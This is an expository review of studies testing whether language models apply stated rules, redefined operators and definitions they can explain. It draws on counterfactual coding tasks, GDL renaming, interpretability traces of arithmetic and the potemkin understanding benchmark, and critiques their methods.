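*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven kinds of task, each in its usual form and with a rule altered. One task was addition in base nine, where 14 + 5 is 20 because the digits stop at 8. Another used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items of a list from 1 instead of 0, as real languages such as MATLAB and R do. The last item of a list `x` is `x[len(x) - 1]` in Python and `x[len(x)]` in ThonPy.

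A model might do badly on such a task because it missed the instruction, so the researchers added a much easier question whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. For ThonPy, they asked the model to run very simple code, such as picking one item from a list. The models usually passed these checks. They beat chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently did worse than on the usual versions.

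The ThonPy check requires a small amount of tracing, so a model that passes it can apply the rule, not just recite it, when the task involves little else. The later failures therefore suggest that the models stopped applying the rule, or made other mistakes, when a task had more parts.

A model can adopt a stated meaning in a simple case. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the researchers told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. In some other cases, both candidate words became more likely, which the researchers attribute to the prompt mentioning them.

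### Swapped operators

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, put a language's complete formal rules in the prompt and then changed what its symbols meant. The language, C\*, is a small version of C with whole numbers, assignments, conditions and loops. Each formal rule has a condition above a line and a conclusion below it. The usual rule for `+`, slightly simplified, is

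$$\frac{v_3=v_1+v_2}{\langle v_1+v_2,\ \sigma\rangle\rightarrow v_3}$$

Here *σ* is the program's state, which records the value of every variable. The rule means that the expression `v1 + v2` evaluates to the sum of the two values. In the swapped version, `+` and `-` exchange meanings, and so do `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, and three other pairs. The rule for `+` becomes

$$\frac{v_3=v_1-v_2}{\langle v_1+v_2,\ \sigma\rangle\rightarrow v_3}$$

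Consider a program with these two lines after its declarations:

```
x = (8 + 2);
y = (x * 3);
```

With the usual meanings, `x` is 10 and `y` is 30. With the swapped ones, `x` is 6 and `y` is 2, because `*` now divides. A model that applied the swap only in the first line would give 18 for `y`, and one that applied it only in the second would give 3, since division in C\* drops the remainder. Either mistake makes the whole answer wrong, because an answer counts as correct only if every variable has the right final value.

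Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in text. A model has few prior associations with these letters, so it has to rely on the rules. This version is more demanding than the swap in one respect, because it also replaces `=`, `while` and `break`, which the swap doesn't change.

The researchers first tested whether the models could read the notation by having them match formal rules with English descriptions, in both directions, from five options that were closely related where possible. Most models scored near 100%, even with the swapped rules. Choosing the right description is easier than giving one, and a model could match "subtract" to a minus sign without recognizing that the rule is about `+`. Still, these scores make it unlikely that the later failures came from misreading the notation.

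The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. Four answer without a long reasoning phase (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and two Qwen2.5 models), and seven reason first (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, QwQ 32B and three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). The table shows how often some of them got all the final values right in 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines.

| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
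|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues report that changed meanings and more complex programs lowered accuracy by up to 40–60 percentage points, from levels of up to 90%. Some individual drops were larger, such as the 92 points DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost when the operators swapped meanings. It lost only 18 points when unfamiliar letters replaced the operators. As the explanation from priors predicts, the model could follow new rules for symbols it didn't know but not for `+`.

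Reasoning step by step didn't solve the problem for the four models that don't reason by default. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings, but with the swapped meanings accuracy fell from 5% to 2%. Writing out the steps helps a model keep track of a calculation, but it doesn't help if the model still adds at every `+` after the symbol's meaning has changed.

A model can fail to override a familiar meaning when the rules are in one format and mostly succeed when they are in another. The results above come from 78 rules that break execution into very small steps. With an equivalent set of 36 larger rules, in a notation called K, QwQ 32B's accuracy on the swapped operators rose from 7% to 71%. K's symbol for ordinary addition differs from the language's own `+`, so a swapped rule may look less like a misprint. But o3-mini's accuracy fell from 63% to 41% in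 K, so this can't be a general explanation.

The swap did much less harm in a separate task, where the models had to name the formal rules that apply to a piece of code whose variables keep their values until the last step. QwQ 32B's accuracy with the small-step rules fell only from 49% to 44%, whereas its accuracy on final values fell from 98% to 7%. The model may often have found the right rule for `+` and then calculated with the operator's usual meaning. However, the two tasks used different code, and a model can often find an operator's rule by looking for its symbol.

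### Longer programs

In the hardest task, the models had to write out a full trace, listing every rule the program used and the values of the variables after each step. Only four models got any traces completely right, and the best was Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 35% with the swapped meanings, 35% with the unfamiliar symbols, and 32% with the usual ones. Changing the meanings didn't lower this model's score, so its poor result reflects the difficulty of producing a long, exact record. The prompt also told the models to assume that all the rules were correct, so they had less reason to treat an odd rule as a mistake than they did with the missing rules in *farmers*.

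We can compare the final values for programs of different sizes to see how length and changed meanings interact. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used programming contest solutions that a language model had translated (median 106 lines) and randomly generated programs (median 794 lines).

| Model | Median lines | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
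| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 794 | 69% | 47% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 106 | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 794 | 55% | 23% | 17% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the swap alone costs one point in short programs, and moving from the short programs to the random ones costs 30 points with the usual meanings. The two changes together cost 60. A tendency to slip back into the usual meaning that is too weak to notice in 19 lines can spoil most programs of several hundred. (The random programs are also much more deeply nested, so length isn't the only difference.)

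Only part of this extra loss comes from priors. In the random programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 22 points with unfamiliar symbols and 30 with swapped ones, so most of the loss could come from having to look up new meanings. In K, the losses were 20 and 43 points, so the symbols' usual meanings could account for more of the loss there.

Unfamiliar letters also use more tokens, roughly doubling the length of the random programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues tried single-token symbols, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy didn't improve. But they tested this only on the short programs, so the extra tokens may still have lowered accuracy on the long ones.

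### Predicting exit codes

These tasks require many steps, so a model might fail at them even if it had no trouble with the new meanings. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for a much shorter answer in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. Given the same language and rules, a model had to decide whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule described the error. They started with 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each. The copies contained a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, or an undeclared variable.

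They tested nine open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest, was correct on 98% of the short programs when symbols had their usual meanings, 88% when the symbols were unfamiliar and 71% when familiar symbols were swapped. Across all nine models, however, unfamiliar symbols lowered accuracy more, by a median of 32 points compared with 19 for swapped symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues found the reverse when they asked for final values.

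The reversal probably has to do with the choice of errors. The unfamiliar symbols replace `break` and `continue`, and the models became especially bad at recognising errors that involve these keywords. The swap doesn't change either keyword, the remainder operator or the names of variables, so it hides only one of the five errors, division by zero. With swapped operators, a line such as `a = (3045 * 0)` divides by zero but looks harmless.

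A model that ignored the swapped rules could therefore still be right about five of the six versions of nearly every program, or about 83%. The highest score on the short programs was 81%. The models also became worse at spotting division by zero, and the strongest ones most often erred by accepting a faulty program as valid. So the relatively small drop doesn't mean that the models followed the swapped rules.

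Accuracy fell on longer programs here too, although the answer was just as short. On the random programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 90% with the usual meanings and 57% with either kind of change. Having to write a long answer therefore can't be the only reason models do worse on long programs.

Some errors had nothing to do with priors. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly explained that the code took a remainder after division by zero, but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The researchers counted this as wrong. The model seems to have just picked the neighbouring number from a long list.

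### Renamed symbols in GDL

These experiments gave new meanings to the language's own symbols. In their study of how models trace GDL games, Świechowski and colleagues instead kept the keywords and changed the names that a game's author is free to choose, such as `cell` and `opponent`. One version replaced `cell` with a random string (`AoinIj6`), another with a numbered placeholder (`term12`), and a third with ordinary words (`openvessel`). The table shows how often the models gave the exact position after five moves, averaged over the 35 games.

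| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Dictionary words gave the lowest average for every model. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that these words keep their everyday meanings, which conflict with the rules of the game. A random string has no everyday meaning and is easy to tell apart from other random strings. Placeholders such as `term12` and `term13` also have no misleading meaning, but they look so similar that a model may mix them up.

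For Gemini 2.5 Pro, there is only weak evidence that misleading words are worse than meaningless ones. The difference between dictionary words and random strings is statistically significant (*p* = 0.037), but the difference between dictionary words and placeholders is not (*p* = 0.20). Much of the gap also comes from three closely related games, two versions of Othello and one of Reversi, on which the model's exact-match scores were 5%, 5% and 0% with dictionary words and 65%, 65% and 70% with placeholders. Without these games, the averages are 57% for dictionary words and 58% for placeholders. The researchers used one list of replacements for all the games, so a single badly chosen word could have affected all three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap of ten points remains when these games are excluded.

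Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were also smaller on average with random strings or dictionary words than with the original names. It gave fewer exact positions with random strings than with the original names, but the average overlap between its answers and the correct positions was higher, at 0.898 compared with 0.865. Among its inexact answers, the average overlap works out to 0.71 for random strings, 0.69 for dictionary words and 0.49 for the original names. A model that had misunderstood a game because of its misleading vocabulary would probably make larger errors, at least in some games, so many of the near misses could be slips in handling unfamiliar names.

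Replacing names such as `cell`, `king` and `capture` with random strings lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only nine points, and the loss isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). The model must have worked out most of the positions from the structure of the rules. If it had only predicted what usually happens to things with those names, without applying the rules, the random strings should have ruined its answers, because no text in its training describes what happens to an `AoinIj6`. Memory of published games can't explain the result either, unless the model recognised a game from its structure alone.

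The weaker models fit the verbal account better. GPT-OSS 120B kept only about a fifth of its accuracy with random strings. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have been helped by the names, because its accuracy loss with placeholders grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten. Names such as `cell` may help a model keep track of many facts over a long calculation, even if it doesn't need them to apply a single rule.

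The renaming doesn't show whether a model would follow a new definition of a GDL keyword, because `next`, `true` and `legal` kept their names and meanings. The swapped operators are closer to that case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed their stated meanings almost perfectly in short programs. So if Gemini left a persistence rule out of a short game, a prior about `next` would be a less likely reason than it would be for QwQ 32B. But a redefined operator is visible in the code the model traces, whereas a model writing a game has to notice that a persistence rule is missing.

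## Whether explaining and doing use separate processes inside the model

Scarce code and strong priors describe what a model has learned from its training text, but not what goes wrong inside it when it defines `next` correctly and then writes a game with no persistence rule. There are three main accounts of this failure.

On the separate-routes account, the model produces definitions with one set of internal components and code with another, and the definition never reaches the second set. On the unused-knowledge account, the model could use the same knowledge for both tasks but doesn't when asked to write a game. On the execution-slip account, the model uses the knowledge but makes mistakes applying it, for example by writing persistence rules for nine kinds of fact and missing the tenth.

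| Account | Restating the rule | Longer programs | Written steps or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | helps little | no special effect | help little, unless a tool does the work |
| Unused knowledge | helps a lot | no special effect | help if they bring up the rule |
| Execution slips | helps little | more errors | help a lot |

A failed reminder is therefore ambiguous, because two of the accounts predict it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar explanations for the gap between recognising what other people believe and acting on it: the ability may be missing, present but not used spontaneously, or present but not connected to the choice of action.

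### Zhang's case for separate routes

Zhang (2025) makes the strongest case for separate processes in *Comprehension Without Competence*. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 is larger. Yet both could explain how to compare decimals by lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that larger models and better prompts won't fix it, because it follows from how language models work.

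The first of the argument's three parts concerns how models represent numbers. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embedding wherever the token appears. The string "9.11" appears in dates and software versions as well as in arithmetic. When Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small Meta model from 2023, continue "9.11 is a", it produced "day" and "tragedy", whereas "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". The embeddings also didn't follow numerical order. The one for "10" was closer to "1" than to "9".

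Zhang next claims that these models can't calculate exactly in a single pass. They are transformers, networks built from layers in which attention gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Zhang argues that attention can only average information already present, so the feed-forward networks have to produce the answer to 43 × 78. Zhang says they can't multiply exactly, so training makes them store patterns instead. As evidence, Zhang compared the model's internal state after each layer with its final state. For both addition and multiplication, the similarity rose gradually from about 0.07 to about 0.48, which Zhang interprets as the layers refining a guess.

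The last claim is that nothing in training makes a model's explanation of multiplication guide its calculation, because training only rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether the text is an explanation or a finished calculation. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), an equation, and a sentence about a worker making parts. On a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions, the model's representations of the instructions were well apart from those of the equations and the worker sentences.

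### Problems with the evidence

A t-SNE map keeps close neighbours together, but the distances between its clusters can mislead. Zhang acknowledges this weakness, but also measured the distances between the groups' average positions without flattening them and got the same result. A more serious problem is that the texts differ. The instruction describes a procedure, while the equation and the sentence about the worker both state the product. Any model would represent such texts differently, even if it used the same components to process them. A researcher would have to intervene in the model to show separate routes, for instance by disabling the components that produce explanations and checking that the model can still calculate.

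The evidence from layers is no stronger. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the internal state tends to approach its final value step by step whatever the network is computing. LLaMA2 splits numbers into single digits, so it has no single embedding for 9.11, and "10" may be close to "1" because it begins with that digit. Later layers have to combine the digits, and there the context can determine whether the number is a date. A model can also produce the right digit without multiplying exactly, because it only has to make that digit more probable than the other nine.

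Zhang also appeals to complexity theory. A transformer that answers at once, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Zhang places multiplication outside this class, but multiplication of whole numbers is inside it, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, though it also doesn't guarantee that training will find a way to do it. The same theoretical work, from 2024, proves that a transformer that writes *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. Zhang treats such steps as a workaround and leaves reasoning and tools out of the main analysis, but an explanation could guide execution through these written steps. When Claude Sonnet 4 explained how to compare decimals, it happened to use 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and compared them correctly.

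Zhang's own multiplication experiment supports the same conclusion. Three models first had to answer without intermediate steps or tools. They then received prompts that broke each multiplication into simpler products and a final sum.

| Correct products | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit numbers, direct answer | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5-digit numbers, steps laid out | 100% | 95% | 5% |
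| 10-digit numbers, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10-digit numbers, steps laid out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A description of the procedure took two of the models from almost complete failure to almost complete success at multiplying 5-digit numbers, which is hard to reconcile with separate processes for explaining and doing. GPT-4o got 95–100% of the smaller steps right but added the results wrongly in 19 of 20 problems. With 10-digit numbers, Claude and Gemini still got nearly all the steps right but got every final sum wrong. The results favour the execution-slip account, although an addition that fails every time looks more like a sum too long for the model to do in that format than an occasional slip. When Zhang lifted the restrictions, the models called external tools and multiplied perfectly.

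### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarises experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, provides better evidence that a model's explanations can fail to match its calculations. The full paper is on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research.

The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 6. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. To find what the arithmetic features respond to, they recorded each one's activity on 10,000 additions, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

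For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and links a 6 and a 9 to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

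The researchers also checked that these features affect the output. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. This gives the separate-routes account some support, since the two skills can evidently develop separately. But the graph only traces how the model produced the answer, so it doesn't show which components produced the explanation. The model may well have used the same feature to write in its explanation that 6 + 9 is 15. The method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation,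 even on short prompts.

The mismatch is also the reverse of the one in the lamp game, because here the model got the answer right but misdescribed how it had reached it. A writer who defines `next` isn't reporting on their own thinking, and the definition can be accurate while the code is wrong. Models may often use methods that differ from those in textbooks. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it, which can still produce correct sums.

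In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether describing a task in words can make a model carry it out. They compared telling a model what to do ("Map a country to its capital city") with showing it examples (Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago). For each kind of prompt, they looked for the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) that mattered most, by copying a head's typical activity into a prompt that gave no useful information about the task and measuring how much more probable the right answer became.

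The 20 most important heads for prompts with instructions and the 20 for prompts with examples had seven in common in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and four in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Most of the heads were different, but the overlap was greater than chance, since these models have hundreds of heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. Davidson and colleagues also added the combined activity of the instruction heads to prompts that contained no instruction, which raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. So instructions and examples work through partly separate components, as the separate-routes account would suggest, but an instruction in words still gets the model to do the task. These tasks were much simpler than writing a game.

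### Reminders and unstated requirements

On the unused-knowledge account, a reminder should help even if it tells the model nothing new. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this with questions about people's beliefs, such as those of a shopper who can't see that the food in a packet has spoiled. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what such characters knew in 99.4% of cases, but correctly predicted what they would do in only 28.9%. A reminder of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%.

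The gain is large, and the reminder can hardly have supplied missing information. But even with the reminder, the model scored only 13 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Without it, the model systematically chose the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew everything would do. Saxena and colleagues also caution that such a recovery doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that remaining errors don't prove it lacked the ability.

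A missing persistence rule is an unstated requirement, because nobody who asks for the lamp game mentions the lamp that stays on. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied such everyday requirements in 14 models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. A well-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

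In two open models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal state whether the hidden requirement applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, though it might have detected differences in wording between the prompts with and without the requirement instead. They then took the internal state from a prompt that stated the requirement and inserted it, at one layer and one token, while the model processed a prompt that omitted the requirement. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

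Li and colleagues conclude that the errors occur because the requirement doesn't reach the decision, not because the model lacks it. For Qwen3-14B, this fits the unused-knowledge account well. For GPT-OSS-20B, stating the requirement in words raised accuracy by 25 percentage points more than a neutral sentence of similar length did. The information could therefore evidently reach the answer, but not through the one internal state that the researchers replaced, which is why the model at first looks like a case of separate routes.

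General advice helped much less than a specific reminder. Telling models to think step by step, list preconditions or break down the goal raised accuracy by only one to four points on average, and made them much more likely to apply a requirement that didn't hold. If the same happens with code, telling a model to "check what persists" might make it carry over facts that should no longer hold, such as whose turn it is.

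Some evidence also comes from code. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) describes a programming problem that a model failed even after three rounds of feedback on its errors. A reworded version with no new information led to a program that passed every test. Vaguer wording also helps on some problems. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) attributes part of this effect to the removal of familiar terms that trigger a memorised but wrong solution. Both findings fit the unused-knowledge account, since the wording seems to affect which of its abilities a model uses.

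The effect of a prompt that adds facts is harder to interpret. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) reports that adding selected facts about a software library to the prompt raised accuracy on the first run from 5.8% to 36.7%. The models may never have learned those facts in training, so the prompt could have supplied new information rather than helped them use what they had already learned.

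Written reasoning can almost completely close a gap between judging and acting. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often models recognise that a task needs an external tool with how often they call one. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases where only the judgement was right exceeded the share where only the action was right by 42.6 percentage points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points. Reasoning couldn't narrow the gap this much if judging and acting used fixed, unconnected processes.

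But a model can state something correctly and still not act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic games stated their beliefs, then earned less than they would have by choosing the best response to them. This favours the view that explaining and doing use separate processes over the view that the model leaves its knowledge unused, since the belief was already in the text. Execution slips could also explain the result, because the models still had to work out the best response.

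### Internal signals of correct code

When a model writes a faulty program, its internal state might still contain information about the fault. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for this information in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder). In one example, where the task was to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to a correct one.

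The researchers showed each model a task with a correct program, then the same task with an incorrect one, and recorded the internal state at the last token of each prompt. Subtracting one state from the other gave a difference for each pair of programs. They then found the direction *v* along which these differences varied most. For a new program that produces the internal state *h*, the score is

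$$s=v\cdot h$$

A higher score means the state more closely resembles those that correct programs produced. In the main test, the model saw four programs for each task, only one of them correct, and the researchers checked whether the correct one scored highest. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The table shows the range across the four models on two sets of Python problems.

| How the researchers picked a program | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
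|---|---|---|
| Highest probability according to the model | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Highest confidence when asked | 24–41% | 7–41% |
| Highest internal score | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The internal signal did better than anything the models expressed in their output. However, the correct programs were the benchmarks' own reference solutions, while other language models had written the incorrect ones, so the signal might partly distinguish the two kinds of author. This seems to matter on BigCodeBench, where the models consistently assigned lower probability to the reference solutions than to the faulty programs (the 5–6% in the table). When the researchers derived the direction from pairs in which one model had written both programs, the score picked the right program on BigCodeBench only 12–33% of the time. On HumanEval, the same direction still worked well for two of the models, reaching 63% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

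In a second test, each model wrote ten programs per task and the signal ranked them, so all the candidates for a task came from the same model. On BigCodeBench, the direction that had done so well in the first test ranked a correct program first less often than random choice did for all four models (1.4% versus 3.5% for Mistral). Other versions of the signal did slightly better than chance, but few of the differences were statistically significant. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder's top-ranked program was correct 85.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a random choice, but a single program sampled with less randomness also scored 85.1%.

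At most, then, these models had some information about correctness that didn't reach their output, which mildly favours the unused-knowledge account. Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether the signal reflects what the code does or only how it looks. They also read it while the model was processing finished code, which a model halfway through writing a game doesn't have. Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise had the whole description to inspect when it diagnosed *farmers*.

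In the medical study *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier that reads the internal state of Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The study calls this a 53-point gap, but the two figures measure different things, since the first compares pairs of cases and the second counts hazards found. The classifier was also trained on labelled cases, so it may have learned a distinction that nothing in the model uses. The result is consistent with separate processes for explaining and doing, but also with knowledge that the model has and doesn't use. Telling these apart would take an intervention during the task, like the one on Qwen3-14B.

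### Competence and performance

Philosophers and linguists have a more general reason not to infer ignorance from failure. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from what the speaker says (performance). Someone who knows English grammar well will still make mistakes when tired or distracted. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to language models in *Deflating Deflationism*, following earlier work by Millière and Rathkopf.

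Grzankowski and colleagues challenge the argument that if a model fails at a task for which a certain ability is enough, we should be less confident that it has that ability. They accept that failures can be evidence of this kind, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the ability. They give the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which models often got wrong. A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its mistake may come from this limited access rather than an inability to count.

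Another of their examples resembles the unused-knowledge account. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. The question sounds familiar enough that they don't check it against what they know, so the wrong answer doesn't show that they lack the knowledge.

Some failures in game description languages have similar explanations. In *battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right facts but spoiled its answers by misplacing brackets, and a model that uses each construct correctly nearly every time can still ruin a long program with a single slip. But such an explanation has to fit the particular mistake and be better than the simpler one, that the model lacks the ability. In the two-lamp game, neither length nor notation is much of an obstacle. If a model defined `next` correctly but left out the persistence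 rule there, the most likely explanation other than a missing ability would be that the request hadn't prompted it to recall the rule. If it repeatedly left out the rule even after a specific reminder, a missing ability would become the better explanation.

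## How to test whether a model can use what it explains

Telling these explanations apart requires a test in which a model explains something and then uses it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind, though it doesn't involve code. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and were then tested on whether they could use the ones they had correctly defined. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

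### The potemkin study

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings, and they call such a set of questions a keystone.

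Formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept assigns 1 to every text that uses the concept correctly and 0 to every text that doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone *S* is a minimal set of texts such that, for every *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub>,

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

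A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but differs from it somewhere else. An exam that is valid for people can therefore be invalid for a model that misunderstands concepts in ways people don't. The definition also covers occasional slips, since a model that uses a concept correctly 999 times out of 1,000 still differs from *f*\*. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model misunderstands the concept in a strange way or understands it correctly and made a mistake in applying it.

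In the experiment, the researchers first asked each model to define a concept. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B, and newer models have since superseded all of them. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. To test whether each model could also use the concept, they had it say whether given examples fitted (classify), produce an example under certain constraints (generate), and change an example so that it did or didn't fit (edit).

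| After a correct definition | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potemkin rate, all models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Lowest potemkin rate | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.23 (Claude) | 0.29 (Claude) |
| Highest potemkin rate | 0.66 (Qwen) | 0.62 (Qwen) | 0.52 (Qwen, DeepSeek-R1) |

The first two rows differ for classification because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers for this task. A model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time, so after doubling, a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − *k*)/2 of them wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − *k*, the share it guessed. A potemkin rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The rescaling makes classification look like the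 hardest task, although the models made fewer errors on it than on the other two.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results, and halves all three columns to get error rates of 28%, 20% and 20%. Only the 28% is right, because the researchers doubled only the classification figures, as the appendix to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* states. The game theory results confirm this. When Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL generated examples, their error rate was 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which means that every answer was wrong. If the 1.00 had been a doubled figure, half the answers would have been right and the standard error could not have been zero.

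Still, some of these failures may not have involved the concept. The game theory prompts asked for things like a 3 × 3 matrix with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse), so a model could understand the concept and still get the numbers wrong. One constraint is impossible if read literally. It requires a symmetric game in which every number in the two players' combined payoff matrix is different, but both players in such a game get the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. Each model also generated only one example per concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no generating or editing errors on psychological biases.

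Some of the scoring is questionable too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a web page with sample items from the benchmark, includes a game in which two people can dress up or down for a date, and the model has to change the payoffs to make the game symmetric. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each person a payoff of 2 if they both dress up, 5 if they both dress down, and −10 if they dress differently. That game is symmetric, but the answer is marked incorrect. A later part of the answer may have contradicted these payoffs, or the scoring program may have required another format.

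The LessWrong post's most important objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they have learned, so a correct definition isn't a reliable keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that their tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these examples don't show how often people would fail. Three psychologists judged each case for the psychology questions, so their rate of disagreement could have provided a rough baseline.

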